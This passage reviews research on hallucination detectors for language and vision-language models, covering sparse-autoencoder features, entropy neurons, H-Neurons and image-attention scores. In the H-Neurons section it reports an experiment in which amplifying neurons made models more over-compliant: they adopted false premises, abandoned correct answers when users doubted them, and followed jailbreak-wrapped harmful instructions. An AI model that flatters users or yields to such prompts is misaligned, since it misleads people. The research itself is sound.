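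Chen and colleagues trained and tested on 1,800 short answers from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, then tested on 4,000 TriviaQA answers without retraining. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| HaloScope, a probe on several layers | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| HalluSAE | 0.93 | 0.80 |

HalluSAE's lead is much smaller on TriviaQA, where it beats HaloScope by 1.5 points, than on HaluEval. The 0.93 score may be a little high, because the layer comparison appears to use all 1,800 answers, including those in the test set. The paper gives conflicting figures for the training set size (1,440 and 1,260) and the TriviaQA score (0.804 and 0.840).

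Chen and colleagues describe the selected features as causing hallucinations, but C measures only a feature's direct effect on the output. C leaves out indirect effects, such as those a feature at layer 23 has through the 18 layers after it. They calculated C from activations and weights, without changing the features to see how the model's output would change.

### Chance findings among thousands of features

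With 131,072 features to choose from, some will look related to hallucination by chance. Even if none were, about 1,300 would pass a test with a 1% false-positive rate. Testing on new answers keeps these chance correlations from inflating a detector's overall AUROC, because they don't carry over to new data, but it doesn't show that any particular feature in the detector is related to hallucination.

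Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, borrows a method from statistics called model-X knockoffs. For each feature it generates a fake one with the same pattern of correlations with the other features, but without using the labels. A classifier then trains on the real and fake features together. Each real feature gets the score

W = |weight of the real feature| − |weight of the fake one|

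A useless feature is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many useless features have strongly positive ones. The method keeps features with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and q is the tolerated share of false discoveries. If 40 features have scores of at least 0.2 and three have scores of −0.2 or lower, the ratio is 4/40, which just passes when q is 0.1.

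Enkhbayar tried this on the sentiment of film reviews, using Pythia-70M, a very small model. He took the 512 most active of 32,768 features and kept 129 with q set to 0.1, so on average at most about 13 of those should be false discoveries. The method limits false discoveries but not misses, so it can reject a feature that has a weak effect or largely repeats another feature. The result therefore doesn't support his conclusion that the other three quarters carry no relevant signal. The limit on false discoveries is only guaranteed if the distribution of the features is known. Enkhbayar approximates it with a Gaussian, which is a poor match for activations that are mostly zero.

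Neither RAGLens nor HalluSAE applies a correction of this kind. Ferrando's method reduces the risk of chance findings by requiring a feature to separate known from unknown names in all four categories. A useless feature with an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of passing in each category would pass all four about once in a hundred million. The requirement does not rule out features that consistently respond to something else, such as common words in titles.

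### Are the names accurate?

A feature can have a real statistical link to hallucination even if its label is wrong. Knockoffs test only the link, so they can't detect a wrong label.

For RAGLens, GPT-5 read 24 examples of a feature's activations and summarised what they had in common. It described feature 22790 in Llama-3.1-8B as marking unsupported numbers and times. To test the description, Xiong and colleagues gave it to GPT-5 with 24 new examples, with the most active tokens highlighted, and asked it to predict how strongly the feature would activate. The predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the real activations. This is decent support for the description, though it covers one feature and the highlighting may have made the task easier.

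The researchers ran a better test on feature 37877, which supposedly detects precise numbers that the passage doesn't support. In one example, the model gave the wrong temperature for the "soft ball" stage of making candy. When the researchers edited the passage to agree with the answer, the feature's activation on those numbers dropped, although the answer was unchanged. It also dropped when they removed the passage, which suggests that the feature responds to a conflict with the text and not to false numbers in general. They ran this test on only three examples, all chosen because the feature was highly active on them.

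The feature names in HalluSAE have less support. Chen and colleagues named four features by looking at the answers on which each was most active, and nearly all of those answers were hallucinations. One feature, labelled as a substitution of years, always appeared with the wrong answer "1993". The simplest explanation is that it represents the year 1993, in which case it would also fire when 1993 is correct. HalluSAE selects features that favour particular wrong tokens, so it is likely to select features like this one.

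An accurate description of when a feature fires can still mislead readers about what the feature does. Feature 22790 fires just before invented ages and dates, so a higher activation raises RAGLens's estimate of a hallucination. But when Xiong and colleagues set the feature to a high value after the words "age of", the model wrote "an unspecified age". When they set it to zero, the model invented an age of 25. In this example, the feature seems to discourage the model from inventing details, though it doesn't always prevent it.

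## Neurons tied to confidence and to hallucination

Researchers can also study single neurons without first training an autoencoder. Two groups are relevant to hallucination. Entropy neurons affect how confident the next-token prediction is. H-Neurons are a tiny subset that a classifier selects because their activity predicts wrong answers.

### How entropy neurons flatten a prediction

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies last-layer neurons with very large output weights in several open-weight models. A neuron's output weights determine what it adds to the hidden state. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron should keep them only if they are useful. Yet these neurons have little direct effect on the prediction, because the output matrix turns their contribution into nearly the same change in every token's score, and softmax ignores a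 change that all tokens share.

Their influence comes through layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden state x just before the output matrix:

LN(x) = γ · (x − m) / s + β

Here m is the average of the state's entries, s is their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned constants. Llama models use a variant without m and β. A neuron that adds a large amount in any direction raises s, which shrinks everything else in the state. If the output matrix maps that direction to zero, the only effect on the output is that the token scores move closer together and the probabilities flatten.

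Suppose a hidden state has three entries. The output matrix uses the first as the score for "10" and the second as the score for "9", and ignores the third. For simplicity, suppose the normalisation divides the state by its length and multiplies it by 10. The state (4, 3, 0) has length 5, so the scores are 8 and 6, and "10" has a probability of 0.88. If an entropy neuron adds 12 to the third entry, the length becomes 13. The scores fall to 3.1 and 2.3, and the probability of "10" drops to 0.68, though it is still the top token.

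Real output matrices do have directions that they nearly ignore. A singular value decomposition splits the space of hidden states into perpendicular directions and gives the factor by which the matrix stretches each one. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 directions, the last dozen or so factors are close to zero. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions the effective null space and measure how much of a neuron's output lies in it:

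ρ = |V₀ᵀ w| / |w|

The vector w holds the neuron's output weights, and V₀ contains the k directions that the matrix stretches least. The paper uses k = 12 for GPT-2 Small and k = 40, out of 4,096 directions, for Llama-2-7B. In the example, a neuron with output weights of (0.5, 0, 1.2) would have a ρ of 1.2/1.3, or 0.92. A neuron that wrote in a random direction would have a ρ of only about 0.1 in either model.

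To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the change in the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next. They then repeated the ablation with s held at its original value, which blocks the route through normalisation. Let TE be the average absolute change in the loss from the ordinary ablation and DE the average change with s held fixed. Then

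share through normalisation = 1 − DE/TE

If the two changes were 0.010 and 0.002, the share would be 0.8. Holding s fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and sometimes most of it. The share was around 80% in GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so the explanation is incomplete for those two.

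In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing the normalisation scale s with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, until no step depended on the size of the hidden state. The models became only slightly worse at predicting text. The researchers then fixed the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average activations. This raised the loss in the original model, raised it much less in a control model that had the same fine-tuning but kept its normalisation, and had no effect in the model without normalisation.

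The mechanism almost guarantees this result, since a neuron that writes only into ignored directions can affect the output only through s. The result is still good evidence that these neurons didn't affect the output in any other important way. The model without normalisation was also overconfident, with an average prediction entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of entropy neurons explains the whole difference.

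### Entropy neurons and wrong answers

Entropy neurons seem to act as a hedge. In GPT-2 Small, the strongest one slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents a much larger loss when the model is confidently wrong. For example, after "Mes" in a web page, the model confidently predicted "otherapy", which was wrong, and the neuron's activity reduced the loss from this error.

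Entropy neurons also reduce the model's confidence on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens followed by a copy of them. The model predicted the copy with high confidence because induction heads could look up what came next. When the researchers kept the strongest entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average on the first 100 tokens, prediction entropy on the copy fell by up to 70%. Disabling three induction heads brought the neuron's activation nearly back to its level on the first 100 tokens. This supports Kuleshova and colleagues' suggestion that induction heads excite entropy neurons.

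Their detector, INTRYGUE, corrects for this effect but does not use the neurons' activations. Stolfo and colleagues studied the prediction of ordinary and repeated text and left question answering to later work, so their experiments don't show whether these activations differ between right and wrong answers. A detector built on these activations would also have to outperform the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which already includes the neurons' effect and is much easier to obtain.

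Entropy neurons may matter more when a supplied passage contradicts what the model learned in training. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating them changes which of the two sources the model uses. The effect was in the top 1% of effects from control neurons in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The paper concludes that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context.

Dividing all the scores by the same number can't change which token ranks first, so the shift in source must come partly from the neurons' other effects, or from a measure that counts changes in probability as well as changes in the answer. Either way, high activity in entropy neurons wouldn't be a simple warning sign, because copying less can help when the passage is wrong.

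### Finding H-Neurons

Stolfo and colleagues worked out what a neuron does from its weights. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, instead used labelled answers to search every feed-forward neuron in a model for those that predict errors.

They first needed a measure of how much each neuron contributes at a token. Activation alone is a poor one, because a strongly active neuron with small output weights adds little. They used a ratio called CETT:

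CETT = |h_j| / |h|

Here h_j is the vector that neuron j adds to the hidden state, and h is the total output of its feed-forward block. If h_j has length 0.3 and h has length 6, the neuron's CETT is 0.05. CETT doesn't depend on direction, so a neuron that pushes towards the right answer can have the same CETT as one that pushes away from it.

The training examples came from TriviaQA. Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time, without any refusals. This gave 1,000 questions of each kind. EigenScore tends to miss consistent mistakes like these. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that state the answer, such as a name or a date, and the researchers averaged each neuron's CETT over those tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response.

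A logistic regression then learned to separate the answer tokens of wrong responses from everything else, including the answer tokens of correct responses and the filler words of both. The filler words are there to stop it from choosing neurons that are simply active all the time. (The formula printed in the paper labels correct answers as the hallucinations, which contradicts the text and is probably a misprint.) The regression minimises

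loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ · (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

where each θ is one neuron's weight. The penalty, known as L1, pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, the classifier used 0.02 neurons per thousand, or about nine.

Gao and colleagues picked the λ that gave the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the chosen neurons suppressed. This criterion favours neurons that the model can do without, which matters for the later experiments.

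### Detection by a handful of neurons

The table gives the classifier's accuracy as a percentage on balanced sets, where guessing gives 50. The figures in brackets come from a classifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the last column covers questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine's manufacturer. All the classifiers were trained only on TriviaQA.

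| Model | Neurons used, per thousand | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
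| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

It's impressive that so few neurons carry this much information. Scores are lower on Natural Questions and BioASQ than on TriviaQA, but the chosen neurons still beat random ones by 7 to 17 points. Random neurons are a weak baseline, though, and the comparison doesn't include a plain probe or the model's own confidence.

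The results on questions about invented things are the least convincing. Gao and colleagues write that H-Neurons consistently beat random neurons in every setting, but in Llama-3.1-8B, H-Neurons did worse than both random neurons and guessing. The scores above 90% may overstate how well the method detects hallucinations. The only good response to a question about a nonexistent medicine is to decline or say that it doesn't exist, so the classifier may be separating refusals from confident answers, which is easier than separating true answers from false ones. In Mistral-7B, even random neurons scored 80.9%.

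### Turning H-Neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model ran. They hypothesised that these neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when it is false or harmful, and that hallucination is one result of it. They tested four other forms of over-compliance:

- answering a question with a false premise, such as one about the feathers of cats
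- adopting false information from a supplied passage
- abandoning a correct answer when the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- following harmful instructions wrapped in a prompt designed to get past the model's safety training

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four tests in all six models. The average slope was 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit, compliance rose by seven to nine points between a factor of 0 and a factor of 3. The trend wasn't always smooth, and in Gemma-3-4B the tendency to back down rose and then fell.

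These experiments link H-Neurons to compliance more convincingly than to hallucination. None of the four tests measures ordinary factual errors. The test with a supplied passage treats an answer that follows the passage as a failure, while a detector of contextual hallucinations would classify the same answer as faithful. Gao and colleagues don't describe a control that scales random neurons, so some of the change may come from disturbing the model in any way. They concede that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination effectively.

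They also asked whether the neurons acquire this role when a model first learns to predict text or later, when developers train it to follow instructions. They applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the base versions of the same six models. The AUROC was well above 0.5 in every model on all three question-answering datasets, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the Mistral models. Instruction training had also changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. On a ranking from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed), where random neurons would average 0.5, the H-Neurons averaged 0.97 in Mistral-Small but only a little over 0.58 in some of the other models.

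This is good evidence that the predictive signal exists before instruction training. It is weaker evidence that hallucination itself originates that early, because a neuron that responded only to unfamiliar topics would also predict errors in both the base and instruction-trained versions of a model. The compliance tests used the instruction-trained versions, so they don't show that H-Neurons promote compliance in base models.

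### Transfer beyond question answering

Gao's detection tests use only factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on a wider range of tasks: answering general knowledge questions from TriviaQA, picking the right legal holding, classifying the sentiment of financial news, answering school science questions, judging whether an action is wrong, and deciding whether code has a security flaw. They trained a sparse classifier on each task and tested it on all six. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models.

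| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

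The classifier averaged 0.783 on its own task and 0.563 on a different one, and the gap was at least 0.16 in every model. The only sizeable transfer was between the law and science tasks, which are both multiple choice. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the two tasks share a kind of structured reasoning, but the shared format could be enough to explain the transfer.

Format might also explain the strangest results. In Nemotron-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually ranked right and wrong answers in reverse. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as the same neurons signalling errors in one domain and correct answers in another. However, both tasks have only two possible answers. If the model's mistakes on code are mostly "yes" answers, the classifier could have learned to recognise "yes", which might usually be right on moral questions. The same classifier scored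 only 0.563 on code, so it had learned little about errors there.

Vaddi and Vaddi then repeated the scaling experiment on three of the models, with 200 held-out questions per task. Setting the H-Neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), which would be about seven answers in 3,600. Tripling their activations changed it by −0.0006. Scaling random neurons had no visible effect either. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that H-Neurons are markers of hallucination but have little influence on it. They also warn that suppressing the wrong neurons could increase errors, though their null result doesn't support this.

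### A five-step check

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, asked whether the neurons the classifier picks are special or whether others would work as well. The L1 penalty is a known reason for doubt, because it can make the choice between two neurons arbitrary if they are always equally active. Giving one neuron a weight of 2 and the other 0 produces the same predictions as giving each a weight of 1, and the penalty is also the same, because |2| + |0| = |1| + |1|. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, would be 4 for the first option and 2 for the second, so the regression would spread the weight over both neurons.

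Their protocol has five steps:

1. Check whether each chosen neuron is strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier left out.
2. Refit the classifier on resampled training data and measure how much the chosen sets overlap. The overlap is the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in either set, so two sets of ten with six in common score 6/14, or 0.43.
3. Refit with an L2 penalty and check whether the same neurons come out on top.
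4. Scale the chosen neurons and compare the effect with that of random neurons from the same layers.
5. Repeat the selection on other datasets and models and count the neurons that recur.

They applied it to Gemma-3-4B and to MedGemma-4B, a related medical model, using TriviaQA, BioASQ and Natural Questions. The classifier kept between two and ten of the 348,160 neurons. With Gemma, its AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on Natural Questions, and MedGemma was slightly worse on all three. Detection therefore replicates. However, their claim to exceed the original results on two datasets compares how far the AUROC is above 0.5 with the original's gain in accuracy over random neurons, and these measures aren't comparable.

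The first three steps gave these results for Gemma:

| Check | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to one left out | More than 30% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Average overlap between sets from resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Chosen neurons that also rank at the top under L2 | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

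Every result crosses its warning threshold. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are rules of thumb, but with correlations this common, a different sample of questions could easily have produced a different list of "hallucination neurons". Vaddi and Vaddi found similar instability, with an average overlap of 0.47 when they refitted their classifiers with different random seeds.

In the fifth step, the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, the TriviaQA and Natural Questions sets shared one, and the BioASQ and Natural Questions sets shared none. One neuron in layer 16 appeared in Gemma's sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ and in MedGemma's set for BioASQ, so it is a reasonable candidate for closer study.

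Detectors can transfer between datasets even when the neurons don't match. For Gemma, the classifier trained on TriviaQA scored 0.87 on BioASQ and 0.72 on Natural Questions. The classifier trained on BioASQ scored 0.97 on BioASQ but only 0.63 on TriviaQA and 0.65 on Natural Questions, and with its original cut-off it did no better than guessing on either.

In the fourth step, Cavus and colleagues make the paper's most doubtful claim, that the chosen neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. Zeroing the chosen neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2% and MedGemma's accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops were statistically significant, but the test compares the altered model with the unaltered one rather than with the random-neuron condition. Zeroing random neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large as the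 one from the chosen neurons. It raised MedGemma's accuracy to 50.4%, a gain of 1.8 points and a larger change than the chosen neurons caused.

Silencing H-Neurons slightly lowered accuracy. If these neurons pushed the model towards false answers, silencing them might be expected to raise accuracy or replace false answers with refusals. The neurons may contribute to answering in general, and Cavus and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether the intervention damages other abilities.

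### Why the results differ

The transfer results may differ mostly because the tasks do. Gao and Cavus moved classifiers between sets of factual questions, while most of Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks require the model to choose from a fixed list of answers. Misjudging the tone of a news item is a different kind of failure from inventing a birthplace, so Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment is a fair test of a universal error detector but a harsh test of a detector of factual hallucinations.

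Vaddi and Vaddi also changed CETT by multiplying a neuron's activation by the length of its output weights without dividing by the block's total output. If a block's whole output doubles in size, every neuron's score doubles too, whereas in Gao's version the scores stay the same. Differences in output size between tasks could therefore shift the scores and make transfer look worse.

Both studies required ten right or ten wrong answers out of ten, although Cavus and colleagues describe their labelling as stricter than Gao's. The labels differ in how they treat refusals, which Gao excluded and Cavus counted as wrong. A classifier trained on Cavus's labels may partly detect refusals, which would make detection look better. Counting refusals as wrong also affects the intervention results, because a model that started declining questions it used to get wrong would show no gain in accuracy.

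The most important difference between the intervention studies is the outcome they measured. Gao measured compliance, Vaddi and Vaddi measured the error rate, and Cavus measured accuracy. A neuron could make a model more likely to comply with a user without making it more likely to recall a fact incorrectly. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this possibility, which would reconcile their null result with Gao's result.

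The correlations that Cavus and colleagues found may also explain why zeroing had such tiny effects in both follow-ups. If dozens of neurons carry nearly the same signal, silencing the few that the classifier selected leaves the others in place, so the output should barely change. This doesn't explain why tripling the activations did nothing in Vaddi and Vaddi's models. A better experiment would scale a whole cluster of correlated neurons, compare the effect with that of scaling an equally large random cluster, and count false answers and refusals separately. Cavus and colleagues propose drawing control neurons from these clusters but have not yet done so.

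## Attention to the image in vision-language models

Object hallucination resembles contextual hallucination, with an image in place of the supplied passage. Researchers therefore tried an idea similar to the lookback ratio, measuring how much attention a model gives to the image when it names an object.

### From image patches to SVAR

Most results in this area come from experiments on LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model. Its vision encoder divides an image into a 24 × 24 grid of patches and produces a vector for each. A small network converts these vectors to the size of the language model's token vectors. The resulting 576 image tokens come before the user's instruction, and attention heads can attend to them just as they do to text tokens. MiniGPT-4 instead condenses the image into 32 tokens, each of which can combine information from the whole image.

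The words already in a caption also influence the next one. After a stove and a counter, "microwave" is a likely next word whether or not the photograph shows one. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2024) cites earlier work in which models given only part of their own earlier text repeated the same hallucinated description. If an invented object comes from the text in this way, the model should pay little attention to the image when it names the object.

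Their score, SVAR (Summed Visual Attention Ratio), measures this directly. For each head, it adds up the attention weights on all the image tokens at the moment the model produces the object's name. It then averages the totals over the heads in a layer and adds up the layers:

SVAR = (1/H) · Σ (total attention to the image)

The sum runs over every head in layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5, and H is the number of heads per layer. With 14 layers, SVAR can range from 0 to 14. A low score suggests that the object may be hallucinated.

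Jiang and colleagues chose the layers using the logit lens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, layers 5 to 26 all attend steadily to the image. Up to layer 18, the attention output adds little to the probability of the right object. The image tokens decode to words that match their patches only from layer 19 on. Jiang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the earlier layers gather visual information and the later ones extract its meaning. They acknowledge that the boundary is somewhat subjective.

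They had four models describe 2,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset whose annotations cover 80 kinds of object, and checked each object in the captions against the annotations. LLaVA-1.5-7B named 4,397 real objects and 1,842 hallucinated ones. The table gives the average scores. The last two columns show those scores divided by the number of layers, which is the average share of attention that went to the image.

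| Model | Layers | SVAR, real | SVAR, hallucinated | Share, real | Share, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5–18 | 1.70 | 1.25 | 12% | 9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5–18 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 11% | 8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 3–14 | 2.25 | 1.67 | 19% | 14% |
| Shikra | 3–13 | 5.86 | 5.43 | 53% | 49% |

The gap is in the expected direction in every model, but it is only three to five percentage points. SVAR detected hallucinations with an AUROC of about 74% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On Shikra, it did no better than an existing method that applies the logit lens to every image token. Shikra attends heavily to the image in nearly every layer, which leaves the score less room to vary.

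Jiang and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the separate totals for every head in these layers, and its AUROC was much higher, at 90.2. Unlike SVAR, this detector learns from labels which heads to count and in which direction. Its results give little support to the idea that the middle layers are special, since the same network scored 89.6 with only layers 0 to 4 and 84.3 with only the last five.

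### Attention to the words already written

*PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) measures attention to the caption so far instead of attention to the image. Its Prelim Attention Score sums this attention, averaged over the heads of the first layer, and a high score flags the object as a possible hallucination. The idea is that a model sometimes stops relying on the image and infers the next object from what it has already written.

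They tested this idea more directly by replacing the image and checking how much the prediction changed. For each object, they gave the model the caption up to the object's name with each of a fixed set of other photographs, one for each kind of object in the dataset, and averaged its scores for that name. In a made-up example, "cup" scores 12 with the real photograph and 6 on average with the others, while "bottle" scores 8 and 7.5. The real photograph adds 6 to the score for "cup" but only 0.5 to the score for "bottle", so "bottle" is more likely to be a hallucination.

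This test had an average AUROC of 82.2 over three models and two datasets, which is fairly good evidence that many invented objects depend only weakly on the image. However, the test requires 80 extra passes through the model for each COCO object, while PAS requires none. The table compares PAS with other scores that need no training. Internal confidence is the logit-lens method mentioned above, which takes the highest probability of the object's name across all image tokens and layers.

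| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Pascal VOC | MiniGPT-4, COCO | MiniGPT-4, Pascal VOC | Shikra, COCO | Shikra, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 71.7 | 64.3 | 69.8 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 64.4 |
| Internal confidence | 75.1 | 64.6 | 76.4 | 67.7 | 76.0 | 71.3 |
| SVAR | 81.5 | 82.9 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| PAS | 84.2 | 85.1 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 84.5 | 85.3 |

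PAS averages 85.0 and SVAR 80.3, but most of the difference comes from Shikra. On the other two models they are within three points of each other, and SVAR scores higher on MiniGPT-4 with COCO.

Other attention scores did almost as well as PAS on COCO, which casts doubt on the reason given for why PAS works. Attention to the user's instruction, with the sign reversed, scored 84.7 in the first layer, against 84.8 for PAS. Reversed attention to the marker that opens the input, which contains no information about the image, scored 83.5. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the attention weights having to add up to 1, which makes the scores correlated. They argue that attention to the caption is still the better signal because attention to the image scored only 82.1. Shikra also accounts for that gap, since on LLaVA-1.5 attention to the caption scored 84.2 and attention to the image scored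 84.1.

Caption length could drive all four scores. Like the attention sums used on text, PAS grows with the length of the answer. If a head spread its attention evenly over an input of 640 tokens and the caption so far, the caption would get 3% of the attention after 20 tokens and 14% after 100. Errors that tend to come late in a caption would then appear linked to excessive attention to the model's own words.

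### Position and first mentions

*HaloProbe* confirmed that hallucinated objects tend to come late in captions, using LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 5,000 COCO photographs. Attention to the image also falls as the caption goes on, whether the object is real or not. Together, these trends can make average attention lower for hallucinated objects even if they get more attention than real ones at every point in the caption. This table illustrates the effect with invented numbers.

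| Part of caption | Real objects | Average share of attention to image | Hallucinated objects | Average share of attention to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 800 | 0.14 | 50 | 0.15 |
| Late | 200 | 0.06 | 150 | 0.07 |
| Whole caption | 1,000 | 0.124 | 200 | 0.090 |

Within each half of the caption, the hallucinated objects get slightly more attention than the real ones. Over the whole caption they get less, because three quarters of them are in the late half, where all attention is low, while four fifths of the real ones are in the early half. If every object had exactly the average attention for its group, a detector that flags low attention would have an AUROC of 0 within either half but 60 overall, because it would be separating late objects from early ones.

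This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and the real captions showed the same pattern at most positions.

Captions also repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones, which they usually mention only once. Later mentions of an object draw less attention to the image than the first, so at any given position this repetition lowers the average attention to the image for real objects. When the researchers compared only first mentions at the same position, the gap between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

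This is a serious problem for SVAR, though the comparison isn't exact. *HaloProbe* averages attention over the 20 most attended patches, while SVAR sums it over all 576. Using only the top 20 gives attention sinks more influence, which could raise the average for hallucinated objects. A direct test would compute SVAR for first mentions at matched positions.

A detector can still legitimately use an object's position in the text, but finding that position doesn't require looking inside the model. A classifier given only an object's position, its number of mentions and whether this was the first mention reached an AUROC of 81.7 on LLaVA-1.5-7B. This roughly matches SVAR's best result on the same model and is within three points of PAS, although the test samples differed.

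### Combining position with internal signals

*HaloProbe* handles the problem by estimating the two kinds of evidence separately. It uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

odds that the object is real = odds given its position and repetition × likelihood ratio of the internal signals

The likelihood ratio says how much more often such internal signals occur with real objects than with hallucinated ones in the same position. To estimate it, the researchers rebalance the training data so that half the objects at each position and repetition count are real. Position then can't predict the label, and a network trained on this data must use the internal signals. If the network's output is f, the likelihood ratio is f/(1 − f). A second, much smaller network learns the probability g from position and repetition alone, on the original data. Multiplying the odds and converting back to a probability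 gives

P(real) = f · g / (f · g + (1 − f) · (1 − g))

When the internal signals count slightly against an object, with f = 0.4, its position can decide the outcome. If the object appears early, where g is 0.9, P is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 0.86, and the method accepts it. If it appears late, where g is 0.5, P is 0.4, and the method flags it.

The first network has 4,102 inputs. For each head, it receives the average attention to the 20 most attended patches and the entropy of that attention, at both the current token and the next one. The other inputs are three measures of the model's confidence and the three external clues. The table shows how the AUROC changed when the researchers replaced some of the inputs with random noise.

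| Inputs kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 93.5 |
| Attention and confidence | 92.1 |
| Confidence, position, repetition and first mention | 82.8 |
| Position, repetition and first mention | 81.7 |

Attention therefore contains a lot of information that is lost in the overall total. Some of that information is just position in the caption, since a network can probably estimate the caption's length from thousands of attention values. On a test set balanced by position, the first network kept most of its signal, with AUROC falling from about 92 to 88.

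Separating the two kinds of evidence affected the score less than the choice of inputs. An ordinary network trained on unbalanced data scored about the same as the balanced one on both test sets (92.2 and 87.6, against 92.3 and 87.7). Separating the evidence helped in a deliberately hard test, which took hallucinated objects from positions 10 to 30 and real ones from positions 110 to 130. The Bayesian version was right 62.3% of the time on this test and the ordinary network 52.7%, so neither did well when position was misleading.

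The detector can also choose between drafts. At each step, the system generates five continuations of 20 tokens and keeps the one with the best score. With LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 52.0% with ordinary beam search to 25.2%. With Qwen3-VL, a newer model that makes fewer errors, it fell from 25.8% to 15.6%. The captions still covered the real objects about as well.

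HaloProbe is only loosely a mechanism-based detector. The researchers had a reason for choosing attention, but they don't explain what the useful heads do. The network learns how to use the thousands of values it receives.

### What the attended patches contain

Another response is to look at the content of the patches that a model attends to. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for 500 COCO photographs. It found that when the model names an object, attention to the image dominates in layers 20 to 27, and the amount in those layers is similar for real and hallucinated objects.

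These layers come after the ones that SVAR uses, so the result doesn't contradict the averages that Jiang and colleagues reported. *HaloProbe* suggests an explanation for the difference. Attention to the image drops quickly over the course of the caption in the first ten layers but stays fairly stable in the last ten. Where attention doesn't fall with position, errors that come late in the caption can't create a gap in average attention, and a simple comparison finds none.

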